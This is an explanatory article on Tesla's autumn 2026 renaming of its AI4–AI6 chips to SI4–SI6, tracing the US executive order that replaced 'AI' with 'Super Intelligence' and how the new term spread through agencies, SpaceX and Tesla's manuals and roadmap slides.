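# Tesla's renaming of its AI chips to "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in autumn 2026

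## Tesla's chips and their names before the change

In autumn 2026 Tesla renamed three of its chips from AI4, AI5 and AI6 to SI4, SI5 and SI6, where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". By 28 October Tesla's owner's manuals used the term "SI Computer", according to 凤凰网's *弃用AI改称SI* (2026), a story from the Chinese technology site IT Home. The change got wider notice on 6 November, when Tom's Hardware published *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding*, an article on a company presentation that used the new chip names.

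The term "Super Intelligence" comes from the US government, which in September ordered its agencies to write it in place of "artificial intelligence". Tesla had changed chip names before. AI4 first went into cars as "Hardware 4", and Tesla renamed it AI4 about a year later.

### What the chips do

All of these chips are accelerators, which run the arithmetic of neural networks quickly and do little else. A neural network turns one set of numbers into another. In a Tesla, the input is the pixel values of the camera images. The network multiplies them by stored numbers (its parameters), adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple function and hands the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own parameters. After many layers, the output is something the car can act on, such as a path to steer along. The steps are simple but numerous, and most do not depend on one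 another, so an accelerator has thousands of small circuits that multiply and add at the same time. An ordinary processor works through its instructions only a few at a time.

The AI4 computer in current Teslas has about 32 gigabytes of memory and two custom chips, each with three of these calculating units, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4足以实现“超人驾驶”，AI5优先留给Optimus机器人* (2026), another IT Home story. Strictly speaking, an accelerator is one part of the chip, but the press generally uses the word for the whole chip.

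Accelerators serve two purposes, training and inference. Training sets the network's parameters. A computer runs the network on recorded examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this over a vast number of examples. This usually happens in a data centre, on many linked chips. Inference means using the finished network. The parameters stay fixed, and the data pass through once, from input to output. A Tesla performs inference whenever its software steers, and it must do so within a fraction of a second and on little power. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders on 13 June 2024 that a car or a humanoid robot cannot draw ten kilowatts, as a machine in a data centre can, and that Tesla's third and fourth generations of hardware use only a few hundred watts, according to Teslarati's *Tesla 2024 Annual Shareholder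 Meeting transcript*.

The same chip can be used for both. In July 2024 Musk wrote that Tesla also used its car computers in training, with roughly one for every two Nvidia processors, as Tesla North's *Tesla Renaming HW4 AI Computer to AI4, Shares Pics of Dojo 1* (2024) reported.

Chipmakers often state the speed of an accelerator in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, where an operation is a single multiplication or addition. Tesla's official figure for its third-generation chip is 72 TOPS, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026), which relays the analysis in Tom's Hardware. Such ratings depend on the number format. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes much less circuitry than multiplying two 16-bit numbers, so a chip can do more 4-bit multiplications each second, but with less precision. Nvidia's Rubin, a data-centre chip, is rated at 50,000 TOPS in a 4-bit format and 17,500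 TOPS in 8-bit and 6-bit formats. A TOPS figure is therefore a poor basis for comparison without its number format. It is also a maximum, since the circuits sit idle whenever the memory cannot supply data fast enough.

### From Hardware 2.0 to AI4

Tesla originally called its driving computers "Hardware" followed by a number. According to Cristovao's *AI Day*, Hardware 2.5 succeeded Hardware 2.0 in 2017, and Hardware 3 (HW3) arrived in 2019. The names were used loosely, so "Hardware 4" could mean the cameras and computer together, the computer alone, or the type of chip inside it. "AI4" was later ambiguous in some of the same ways.

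Tesla designed the chip in HW3 itself and put it in cars sold between 2019 and 2023, according to ArenaEV's *Tesla admits HW3 isn't enough for FSD*. FSD is Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance and autonomy software. Tesla had promised buyers unsupervised self-driving since its second-generation computer, and when that computer fell short, it fitted HW3 to the older cars (Electrek, 2025). By June 2024, Tesla had been installing HW3's successor, Hardware 4 (HW4), for about a year.

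Hardware 5 was the first chip in the series to get a name with "AI" in it, before it existed as a product. At the June 2024 shareholder meeting, Musk announced that Tesla had completed the design of Hardware 5, "which we're now calling AI 5, because it really is", but left the sentence unfinished to compare Tesla's chips with Nvidia's. He went back to "Hardware 5" more than once in the same speech. A week later he confirmed the new name in a post, which Teslarati reproduced.

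Customers already owned HW4 when Tesla renamed it. On 23 July 2024, in the post about training capacity, Musk wrote, without giving a reason, that Tesla was changing the name from Hardware 4 to "Artificial Intelligence 4 (AI4)". He used the new name in the next line, which mentioned "~40k AI4 computers". According to Notebookcheck, software update 2024.38 changed HW4 to AI4 in the cars' menus but left the older versions as HW3 and HW2.5.

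IT Home reported in October 2026 that Tesla renamed HW4 to reflect hardware optimised for AI tasks, and that HW3 kept its name because Tesla had not originally designed it around such tasks. The story attributes this explanation to nobody at Tesla, and the explanation fits the company's own statements badly. In his June 2024 speech, Musk described the HW3 chip, too, as one for "AI inference". Tesla's *AI Computer Installations*, a page for owners who want an upgrade, describes a computer designed "from the ground up to rapidly process neural networks" and applies the name "AI computer" even to versions 2.0 and 2.5. HW3's weakness is also unlikely to have been an official reason, because in June 2024 Musk was still telling shareholders that Tesla had a long way to go before it reached the limits of HW3. He did not concede until January 2025 that the computer was too weak for unsupervised driving.

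A simpler explanation is that Tesla renamed what it was still selling. It had stopped making HW3 by then, as Singh noted in *Tesla Officially Announces FSD Hardware 5.0*. HW4 was in every new car, and Musk was promoting AI5 to investors in a speech in which he called Tesla "the leader in real-world AI". On this reading, the new name supported a message about the company. Musk gave no reason, so this is an inference, but the timing supports it and the hardware had not changed.

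### The label on the screen

Besides the generation numbers, Tesla had another name for the car's computer. Its menus had long listed it as the "FSD Computer", but software update 2026.2.9, noticed on 1 March 2026, changed this to "AI Computer". Tesla wrote in the release notes that the new wording "does not change the way your features behave", according to EVXL's *Tesla Renames Navigate on Autopilot and FSD Computer in Software Update 2026.2.9* (2026).

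Haye Kesteloo, EVXL's editor, suggested two motives. Tesla wanted a broader label for a chip it hoped to use for more than driving, and it was in court with California's Department of Motor Vehicles over the FSD name. Both are plausible, and the second would explain why the same update removed the word "Autopilot" from the name of a highway feature. Kesteloo also predicted that "FSD" would disappear from Tesla's consumer materials by the fourth quarter of 2026, but the Model Y manual still used the name as of late October.

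Cars in China received the new label, "AI Computer", by June. Tesla changed the heading on the details screen but not the entry beneath it, so the line read, in translation, "AI computer: intelligent assisted-driving computer 4". 新浪网's *特斯拉国内最新 OTA 后,车机 FSD 智驾名称修改,v001 也没了!* (2026) compared the screens before and after the change. "AI Computer" was less than eight months old when Tesla replaced it with "SI Computer" in the manuals.

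### AI5, AI6 and where each chip goes

AI4 runs the driving software in Tesla's current cars. In 2024 Musk said the same hardware was in Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. AI5 was then due in Optimus "and in all cars in about 18 months", which would have been the end of 2025.

AI5 fell behind schedule, and Tesla dropped its plan to put the chip in cars. Tesla did not send the design for manufacture until April 2026, and IT Home gives 2027 as the target for volume production. On an earnings call that month, Musk said that AI4 was sufficient for unsupervised driving and that AI5 would go into Optimus robots and data centres instead, as Electrek (2026) reported. When a car owner asked again on 22 November, Musk replied, "It's going to Optimus. Cars will remain at AI4", as quoted in *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026). He was still using the old names more than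 two weeks after the roadmap with the new names made news. Optimus should get the chip around April 2027, according to 钛媒体's *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, a report on Tesla's third-quarter call.

Musk's confidence in AI4 rests partly on software. At Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting, he said that FSD ran about ten times more efficiently on AI4 than at the start of 2025, and that Tesla had yet to reach the chip's limit, according to 新浪网's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干，AI5先给Optimus人形机器人用* (2026). He made much the same claim in 2024 about HW3, which is used in older cars, but by April 2026 he was saying that HW3 "simply does not have the capability" for unsupervised FSD.

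AI6 is further off. Musk intends it for self-driving, humanoid robots and data centres, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk teases expectations for Tesla’s AI6 self-driving chip*. He has also spoken of an AI7 and an AI8.

The names between AI4 and AI5 are confusing. In April 2026 Musk described an upgrade to the current hardware called "AI4 Plus". ArenaEV wrote that some 2026 Model Y cars already had a three-chip computer called "AI4.5". But The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* cites two people familiar with the matter who say Musk abandoned a planned car chip, also called AI4.5. The two reports may be about different things, one a circuit board and the other a new chip.

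### Dojo

Dojo is a separate family, which Tesla designed for training. In an unusual layout, Tesla joined 25 of the first Dojo chips, called D1, into a single wafer-sized unit with 11 gigabytes of SRAM, a fast on-chip memory, according to ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3*. Tesla wanted to depend less on Nvidia. Early on, it planned for Dojo capacity equal to more than 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips by the end of 2024, according to Byrne's *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training*. In July 2024 Musk expected the equivalent of about 8,000 by that date and called the total "Not massive, but not trivial either".

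Tesla scrapped Dojo in 2025 and moved the project's resources to the AI-series chips, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Fast-Tracks Next-Gen AI Chips as Musk Teases AI6, AI7 Timeline* (2025). Tesla revived it in January 2026, according to Mujtaba's *Tesla AI5 AI Chip Taped Out*, and a third-generation chip, Dojo 3 or D3, is now in development. D3, which had no "AI" in its name to replace, kept that name in the November roadmap.

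| Name up to September 2026 | Name from autumn 2026 | Main purpose | Where it is, or is meant to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 2.0 and 2.5 | SI Computer 2.0 and 2.5 (in manuals) | Inference | Older cars |
| Hardware 3 (HW3) | No confirmed new name | Inference | Cars sold from 2019 to 2023 |
| HW4, then AI4 from July 2024 | SI4 | Inference, with some use in training | Current cars, Optimus |
| HW5, then AI5 from June 2024 | SI5 | Inference, with some use in training | Optimus, data centres |
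| AI6 | SI6 | Inference | Cars, robots, data centres |
| Dojo 3 (D3) | Unchanged | Training | Data centres |

### "Superintelligence" as a research term

The word "superintelligence" had an established meaning in research before Tesla used it for its chips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it similarly, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Under both definitions, excelling in one field is not enough. Bostrom notes in the book that a chess program that beats every human player does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A computer that drove better than any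 person, which is what Musk expects of AI4, would not qualify either. The US government's term "Super Intelligence", written as two capitalised words, has no such requirement and covers everything that federal law calls artificial intelligence.

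## The US order that replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence"

The official sense of "Super Intelligence" comes from Executive Order 14434, an instruction to the departments and agencies under the president's control, which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Its official page is titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, and the Federal Register, the government's journal, published the text on 2 October at 91 FR 63129. Trump used the order to change the executive branch's vocabulary, define the new term and tell his science adviser to draft a law.

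### Whom the order binds, and in which documents

The order binds executive departments and agencies, such as the State Department and the Department of Energy, but not Congress, the courts, the states or private companies. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The requirement covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

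Under another clause of the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting", according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a web page with a dated log of the order's effects. Read literally, this might require officials to act as if they did not recognise the old terms in a letter from the public. In practice it cannot go that far, because agencies administer laws in which "artificial intelligence" is the legal term, and the order applies only to the "maximum extent permitted by law".

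The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the wording of existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stays unchanged unless an agency or Congress later changes it. Trump also gave agencies no deadline for switching to the new term. As Inside the Suits points out, a government page that still uses "AI" breaks no rule, so counting such pages measures how quickly agencies are switching, not whether they are obeying the order.

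### The stated reason

Trump justified the new name in the order by writing that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence. He wrote that frontier systems, the most capable ones, "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", and that they also amplify human ingenuity and let Americans do things in science and medicine that were previously impossible. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the White House made a similar point in its fact sheet, saying the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. That name came from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who used it in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth.

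Trump's argument has some merit. "Artificial" can mean "made by people", but it can also mean "imitation", as in artificial flowers, and nothing like a current frontier system existed when the term "artificial intelligence" was coined in 1955. However, he justified the new name by pointing to frontier systems, then applied it to far more than those.

### The borrowed definition

The order defines Super Intelligence by reference to existing law, as the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code, part of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. That section defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under the statute, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C.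 § 9401* reproduces, these systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to formulate options.

An email spam filter meets this test. People give it the objective of keeping junk out of the inbox. The filter takes in the words and sender of each message, compares them with a statistical model built from earlier mail, and estimates how likely the message is to be junk. If the estimate is high, it moves the message to another folder. The estimate is a prediction, and moving the message changes a virtual environment. A spam filter is therefore artificial intelligence under the statute and Super Intelligence under the order. So is Tesla's driving software, which makes decisions that move a car through a real environment.

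The test does not depend on how well a system performs, so even an inaccurate spam filter qualifies. Because superintelligence in the research sense is defined entirely by performance, a system could qualify as "Super Intelligence" under the order without being close to superintelligence.

The two terms can be confused because people in politics and industry still use the older one. In the first week of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In the research sense, such a ban would stop companies from building a kind of machine that most people regard as hypothetical, but under the order's definition it would also outlaw ordinary software such as spam filters. When Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that humanity could hardly keep control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every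 field", he clearly did not mean everything that section 9401(3) covers.

### Where the term came from

Trump announced the change a week before signing the order. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported on 22 September that official documents were to use the new term. In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly that day, Trump argued that "use of the word 'artificial' makes intelligence fake" (Schwartz, 2026, *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*). "It's not fake," he added. "It's actually amazing."

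Trump also suggested the adjectives "supreme" and "superior" in social media posts, according to Schwartz. He then polled his followers on Truth Social, his social network, where "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc notes that the order mentions no other consultation. The poll reflected the preferences of Trump's own followers and did not give them the option of keeping "artificial".

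Some reporters noticed at once that the term was not new. By the evening of the UN speech, Defense One had published an explainer, Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026), which described the plan as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

On 23 September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, gave a speech to the UN Security Council that Wiley treats as the first outline of the administration's approach to SI. Kratsios argued that further advances would bring economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, and that governments should not create new international structures that could hold innovation back. He also discussed American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and prosecuting harmful uses. The administration was thus presenting its existing AI policy as SI policy within a day of Trump's announcement.

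In an interview on CBS's *60 Minutes* that aired on 8 November, Trump also linked the term with China's president, Xi Jinping, describing him as "all in to SI, as I call it". This is weak evidence that Trump and Xi had any understanding about the name, because the remark concerns Xi's enthusiasm for the technology and came nearly six weeks after the order. With "as I call it", Trump also claimed the term as his own.

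Politico saw a political motive. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes its reporters describing the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The timing fits, as does Trump's complaint that the old word hurt the technology's image by making it sound fake. Trump had already renamed the Gulf of Mexico, Lake Ontario and the Department of Defense. But he has expressed both a wish to improve the technology's image and a belief that the old name was inaccurate, and the two are compatible.

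### Private companies

The order names only departments and agencies (EconoTimes, *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies*, 2026). It does not ask private companies to adopt the term, though some press reports say Trump asked them to.

Trump went further in public posts. On 8 October he wrote on Truth Social that anyone, which would include companies, who says "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence" is "THE ENEMY", according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026). On 27 October he asked when The Wall Street Journal would switch to "SI", though a president has no obvious power to ban a phrase from a newspaper. He also promised that "in short order" the administration would be "officially BANNING" the old term "in all relevant documents, and everything else". EconoTimes observed that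 he gave no date or means of enforcement and did not explain what "everything else" covered.

In one post, Trump loosely pressed private parties to use the term, and in the other he pressed a newspaper by name. Neither post, as reported, included a request to Tesla or any other technology company.

On 29 September, the day of the order, technology executives also signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Compton (2026) reported it as separate from the order in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Trump posted two pages that day bearing his signature and those of six executives. Musk signed for xAI, and the others were Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Stanciuc described the pages as part of the order, but they more likely belong to the accord, since an executive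 order needs only the president's signature. A reader who took them for the order could easily conclude that the companies had agreed to the new vocabulary.

Trump later called this agreement the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", so the executives at least lent their names to something with the term in its title. Deadline, as relayed by Political Wire, described a "morally binding" pact on self-regulation, which is a separate matter from the technology's name. Inside the Suits looked for the text on the White House site on 5 October and did not find it.

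Some companies adopted the term although they had no duty to. On 30 September Michael Dell, who runs the computer maker Dell, put the words "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence" at the top of a post about a product, according to Inside the Suits, and Musk was using the term by 2 October. Companies that sell to the government have a practical reason to learn it, since Wiley expects "SI" to appear in solicitations and other procurement documents.

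### Uneven use in the agencies

The White House was slow to change its own usage. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order used the new term, even referring to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before Trump announced the name. But the menu at the top of the same web page still had the heading "Lead the World in AI". On 2 October, AI.gov, the administration's site for its AI policy, contained 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence", according to Inside the Suits. On 8 October, Trump called users of the old term the enemy, and Axios pointed out that his own White House still used it.

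By 29 October, AI.gov had become "SI.gov | America's Super Intelligence Initiatives" and no longer used "AI" anywhere. The White House website's menu now read "Lead the World in SI", but still contained one "AI.Gov" link.

Other agencies issued instructions during October. The Energy Department told its staff on 14 October that the order applied to its official materials but that they did not have to update anything already published. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal State Department cable that went further, extending the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles while preserving legal language and historical records. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, posted a notice that it was updating its communications.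 New bodies got the new name from the start, including the "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, which Trump announced on 4 October.

Giella found that officials were mostly complying by 6 December, but that both terms were in use. On its page about Pax Silica, a programme to secure the supply chain for AI, the State Department calls the programme its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and later uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced research awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names, including the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization (MAESTRO).

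The State Department page looks like an incomplete edit. The project names are harder to change, because somebody chose them as titles and replacing "AI" with "SI" would ruin an acronym that spells a word. Neither case amounts to open resistance to the order.

### The objections, and the administration's answer

The first official refusal came from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-10-26 on 30 September, a day after Trump's order. It directs state agencies to continue using "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Giella describes this as a direct contradiction of Trump's order, which is true politically but not legally, because Trump instructed federal agencies and Newsom instructed Californian ones.

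The change in federal wording creates a second vocabulary. Jennifer Dickey, a lawyer who advises on data privacy and AI, foresaw the difficulty in *AI by any other name?*, published the day Newsom signed. Organisations will see "SI" in federal material, while state laws, contracts, internal policies and the questionnaires they send to suppliers continue to use "AI". The terms may refer to the same systems in one setting and different ones in another, so someone has to keep track of what each means. Wiley adds that federal wording may also diverge from international industry standards.

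*What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts also consider the name more aspirational than accurate. Their case is strong for the government's full range of systems, which includes spam filters, but weaker for the best frontier models of late 2026, which outperform experts at a growing number of tasks.

Trump has answered by repeating that the name is accurate. On 4 December he called "super intelligence" "a much more accurate term" and said, "It's not artificial, it's super." He added that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". Guy Zidkia, chief executive of mylo AI, gave Giella a fuller defence, arguing that the industry is already moving from specialised algorithms to more versatile systems and that the new term reflects this shift without creating a new technology. But Zidkia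 also defined superintelligence much as researchers do, so his argument supports the word as a name for where AI is going, not for every system that exists today.

### The draft law and Congress

A better definition could remove much of this difficulty, and the order provides for one. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to submit proposed legislation. According to Dickey, the proposal must address a federal definition of Super Intelligence, possible changes to references to AI in existing statutes, and any further executive action that may be appropriate. Wiley expects it to affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws that authorise AI research at the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation.

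Whether Kratsios met the deadline is unclear. No proposal has been made public, but the order required him only to send it to the president. If he keeps the term's present scope, the law will keep treating spam filters as Super Intelligence. If he reserves the term for the most capable systems, it will better match Trump's stated reason for the change, but the government will again need a word for the less capable ones.

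Either way, Congress would have to pass it. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, wrote on X on 1 December that "starting next year" Congress would not call artificial intelligence "SI", though one member cannot guarantee what Congress will do. Lieu made an exception for a frontier language model that is close to "the high bar of super intelligence" or has reached it. That exception would give the term back something close to its research meaning. Until Congress acts, federal law keeps the words "artificial intelligence", and agencies have to keep using them when they apply that law.

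## How the new name spread from SpaceX to Tesla

The new term reached Tesla's chips about five weeks after Trump's order, by way of SpaceX, the rocket company that Musk also runs. On 29 September, the day Trump signed the order, Musk stood beside him outside the White House and took questions from reporters. Musk was using "super intelligence" himself by 2 October, but the chips still had their old names. On 3 October, *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026), a story on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, used the names AI5 and AI6 to report Musk's news that Tesla would cut the memory in two planned chips.

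### "No more AI"

On Sunday 4 October, Musk posted "No more AI" on X, his social network, and wrote that SI was better, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI* (2026). When a user then asked him about renaming SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit, to SpaceXSI, Musk replied, "Yes, we will make that change." Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) quoted the same reply that day. This is the best-documented step in the sequence because Musk replied publicly and both outlets quoted him directly.

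In the exchange, a user proposed the name and Musk agreed in one sentence. He gave no timetable, and SpaceXAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Nobody had required him to change the name, although Trump had told the United Nations that he hoped the world's documents would also use the new term. Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly started saying "super intelligence" too, but TechSpot pointed out that he had not renamed Meta AI.

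Neither outlet reported that Musk mentioned Tesla or its chips that day. His "No more AI" post is better read as a preference than as a rule for every company he runs, because he went on using at least one "AI" chip name.

### Is SpaceXSI the unit's name yet?

SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026, and Musk had already renamed the unit once, to SpaceXAI, in July. TechSpot wrote that another change could confuse a lot of people. The July name had not fully replaced the old one, since Musk's signature on the pages that Trump posted on 29 September was for "xAI", and so three names for the unit were in use within a week.

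The unit's X account still had the old name when Musk made his promise, and its website still had it a day later. TechSpot openly doubted that the change would happen, recalling that Musk had promised a cage fight with Zuckerberg that never took place.

Later reports differ on whether Musk carried out the rename. On 28 October, IT Home's story on 凤凰网 treated it as something he had already done that month. But on 6 November, a month after Musk's post, Tom's Hardware wrote only that SpaceXAI "would be redubbed SpaceXSI", and a ServerNews headline from about the same time, on new buildings for the unit's Colossus 2 data centre, still used "SpaceXAI". Journalists can be slow to pick up a new name, so their usage is only indirect evidence of what the unit calls itself.

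It is unknown whether SpaceXSI is also the unit's legal name. A company can adopt a new public name by using it, for example on a website, but to change its legal name it has to file papers with the state where it is registered. None of these outlets mentions such a filing, and Musk did not distinguish between the two in his reply. If he changed only the public name, the old name would remain in contracts and court papers.

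### Tesla AI becomes Tesla SI

According to IT Home, "Tesla AI" became "Tesla Super Intelligence", or "Tesla SI", after Musk's announcement about SpaceX. Tesla's AI engineers use the Tesla AI name for recruiting and for their posts on X. The renaming is the first sign of the new term at Tesla and the most poorly documented. IT Home did not say who made the change or whether it applied to the team, an account or a web page, and its report dates the change only to between 4 and 28 October.

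Tesla and SpaceX are separate companies, so renaming a SpaceX unit did not automatically change any names at Tesla. Someone at Tesla had to decide to adopt the name too, and if IT Home has the sequence right, that happened within about three weeks of the SpaceX change.

### The owner's manuals

The manuals are firmer evidence, because Tesla writes them and anyone can read them. One sentence in the Model Y manual used three different names for the car's computer in less than eight months, while describing the same job. In March 2026, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the manual's page on the driving software, described how "the Full Self-Driving computer installed in Model Y" uses the camera images, processes neural networks and makes decisions "to safely guide you to your destination". By July, Tesla had changed the name to "the AI computer" and dropped the word "safely". By 28 October, the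 sentence began with the "SI Computer", as IT Home reported.

Trump announced the term on 22 September, so Tesla almost certainly made the last change, the edit to the manual, between then and 28 October. Musk's posts of 4 October make the later part of that period more likely.

IT Home found the new name in the manuals for the Model 3, the Model Y and the Cybertruck, and quoted two further passages. According to one, in the climate control section, certain functions do not work in cars with "SI Computer 2.0 or 2.5". By applying the new name to these early computers, Tesla made clear that "SI" is a label for the whole series, including hardware that Tesla itself found inadequate, and does not indicate higher performance.

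The other passage tells owners that they can find out which computer they have by touching "Controls", then "Software", and looking for "SI Computer". IT Home thought the cars probably did not show this name yet, in which case owners would have found an entry called "AI Computer" instead. IT Home expected a software update to change the name on the cars' screens.

In the spring, Tesla had made its changes in the opposite order. The cars' screens showed "AI Computer" by 1 March, while the manual page still used "Full Self-Driving computer" that month. On its support page for hardware upgrades, Tesla described "our AI computer" and, two paragraphs later, offered some owners an upgrade to "Full Self-Driving computer 3.0". Tesla tends to change names piecemeal, so a leftover "AI" on one of its pages in late 2026 would not be a sign that the company had changed its mind.

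Tesla had not formally announced the new name by 28 October. Based on the manuals, IT Home predicted that HW3 might become SI3, AI4 might become SI4, and the two planned chips might become SI5 and SI6.

### Where the roadmap slides came from

Nine days later, three of the predicted names appeared in the roadmap that Tom's Hardware reported. Anton Shilov wrote in the article that Tesla had applied the term to its new processors and also "retrofits it for old ones". The old chip was SI4, which had been in cars for more than three years.

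Nobody has publicly identified the occasion on which Tesla showed these slides, if it did. Shilov wrote that Tesla "has disclosed" the roadmap, and the article credits its image to Tesla. It also reproduces a post by an X user who was surprised to see the new labels "in this latest presentation". None of this identifies an event, a speaker or an audience. The image credit indicates whose material the picture is, but not how it reached the press.

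The later reports add no independent evidence, because they rely on the first one. ServerNews published its story within a day and listed Tom's Hardware as its only source. On 8 November, 凤凰网 carried a version by the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji, which also credited Tom's Hardware.

Kuai Keji's version is also inconsistent about where the slides came from. Its first sentence describes Tesla as disclosing the roadmap, but its headline uses a Chinese verb that usually means "leaked", and a note in the text refers to the "purported" Tesla slide. The difference matters because Tesla would have chosen the names on a publicly presented slide for public use, whereas a leaked slide might contain working names.

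The note about the "purported" slide concerns SI4's manufacturing process. The slide gives it as 5-nanometre class, but according to Kuai Keji, Samsung makes the chip on an older, 7-nanometre-class process. It would be odd for Tesla to get this wrong about a chip it designed and has sold for years, so the discrepancy is a reason for some caution, but it is weak evidence of a forgery. Companies make mistakes in presentations, and the press could also be wrong, because Tesla has published so little about this chip. Kuai Keji notes that there are no official figures for its speed, memory or power consumption.

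The slides are probably genuine. Their names fit the manuals, which Tesla had already edited, and they repeat an already public plan to make SI5 at both TSMC and Samsung. Someone inventing a slide could have copied both details, so the match is not proof. A statement from Tesla would settle whether the slides are genuine, but none of the three outlets reports one.

ServerNews also extended the new naming to three later chips, adding "SI7, SI8 and SI9" in brackets after Musk's names for them, AI7, AI8 and AI9. The slides reportedly stop at SI6, and the three extra names appear to be the journalist's own extension of the pattern. To support its statement that Tesla now says "super intelligence", ServerNews linked to its earlier story about Musk's promise to rename SpaceXAI, a different company.

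### What kept its old name

The table sets out how far each change had gone by early December.

| Before the change | New name | Evidence for the new name | Old name in later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI (xAI until July 2026) | SpaceXSI | Musk's reply on X, 4 October | Yes, in press reports in early November; legal name unknown |
| Tesla AI | Tesla SI | IT Home, 28 October; exact date unknown | Unknown |
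| "AI Computer" in the manuals | "SI Computer" | Manuals for Model 3, Model Y and Cybertruck, by 28 October | Unknown |
| "AI Computer" on car screens | "SI Computer" expected | None; IT Home's prediction | Probably, as of 28 October |
| AI4 | SI4 | Roadmap slides, 6 November | Yes, by Musk on 22 November |
| AI5 and AI6 | SI5 and SI6 | Roadmap slides, 6 November | AI5 in press reports of Musk's remarks, to 3 December |
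| HW3 | SI3 expected | None; IT Home's prediction | Yes, in press reports in October |
| Dojo 3 (D3) | No change | Roadmap slides, 6 November | Yes, on the slides themselves |
| Full Self-Driving (FSD) | No change | None | Yes, in the Model Y manual |

Musk's remarks of 22 November are the clearest case of an old name remaining in use after the roadmap, but the evidence is slightly weaker than the headlines suggest. TecStudio's *Tesla mantém carros no AI4 enquanto direciona chip AI5 ao robô Optimus* (2026), a Brazilian report from the same day, used the names "AI4" and "AI5". EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw Computing Power* used the same names on 3 December. Both are paraphrases, so the journalists may have chosen the more familiar names. In the reply that Faisal quoted, Musk used "AI4" but called the newer chip only "it".

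新浪网 also used "AI4" and "AI5" in its headline on Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting. The wording is again a journalist's, and translated, so it is poor evidence of which names Musk used there.

His use of "AI4" does not mean that Tesla had abandoned "SI4". He slipped back into saying "Hardware 5" in the speech that introduced the name "AI5", yet Tesla kept the new name for more than two years. His usage is an unreliable guide to Tesla's terminology, at least in the first months after a change.

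The older "Hardware" names have lasted even longer. HW3 never became "AI3", and people still called it HW3 in October, when one of the five leading shareholder questions for Tesla's third-quarter earnings call was about upgrades for cars that have it. Tesla skipped the question, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). Owners of those cars have a practical reason to keep using the old name, because it identifies the computer that Tesla has admitted is too weak for unsupervised driving, and "SI Computer" without a number would not.

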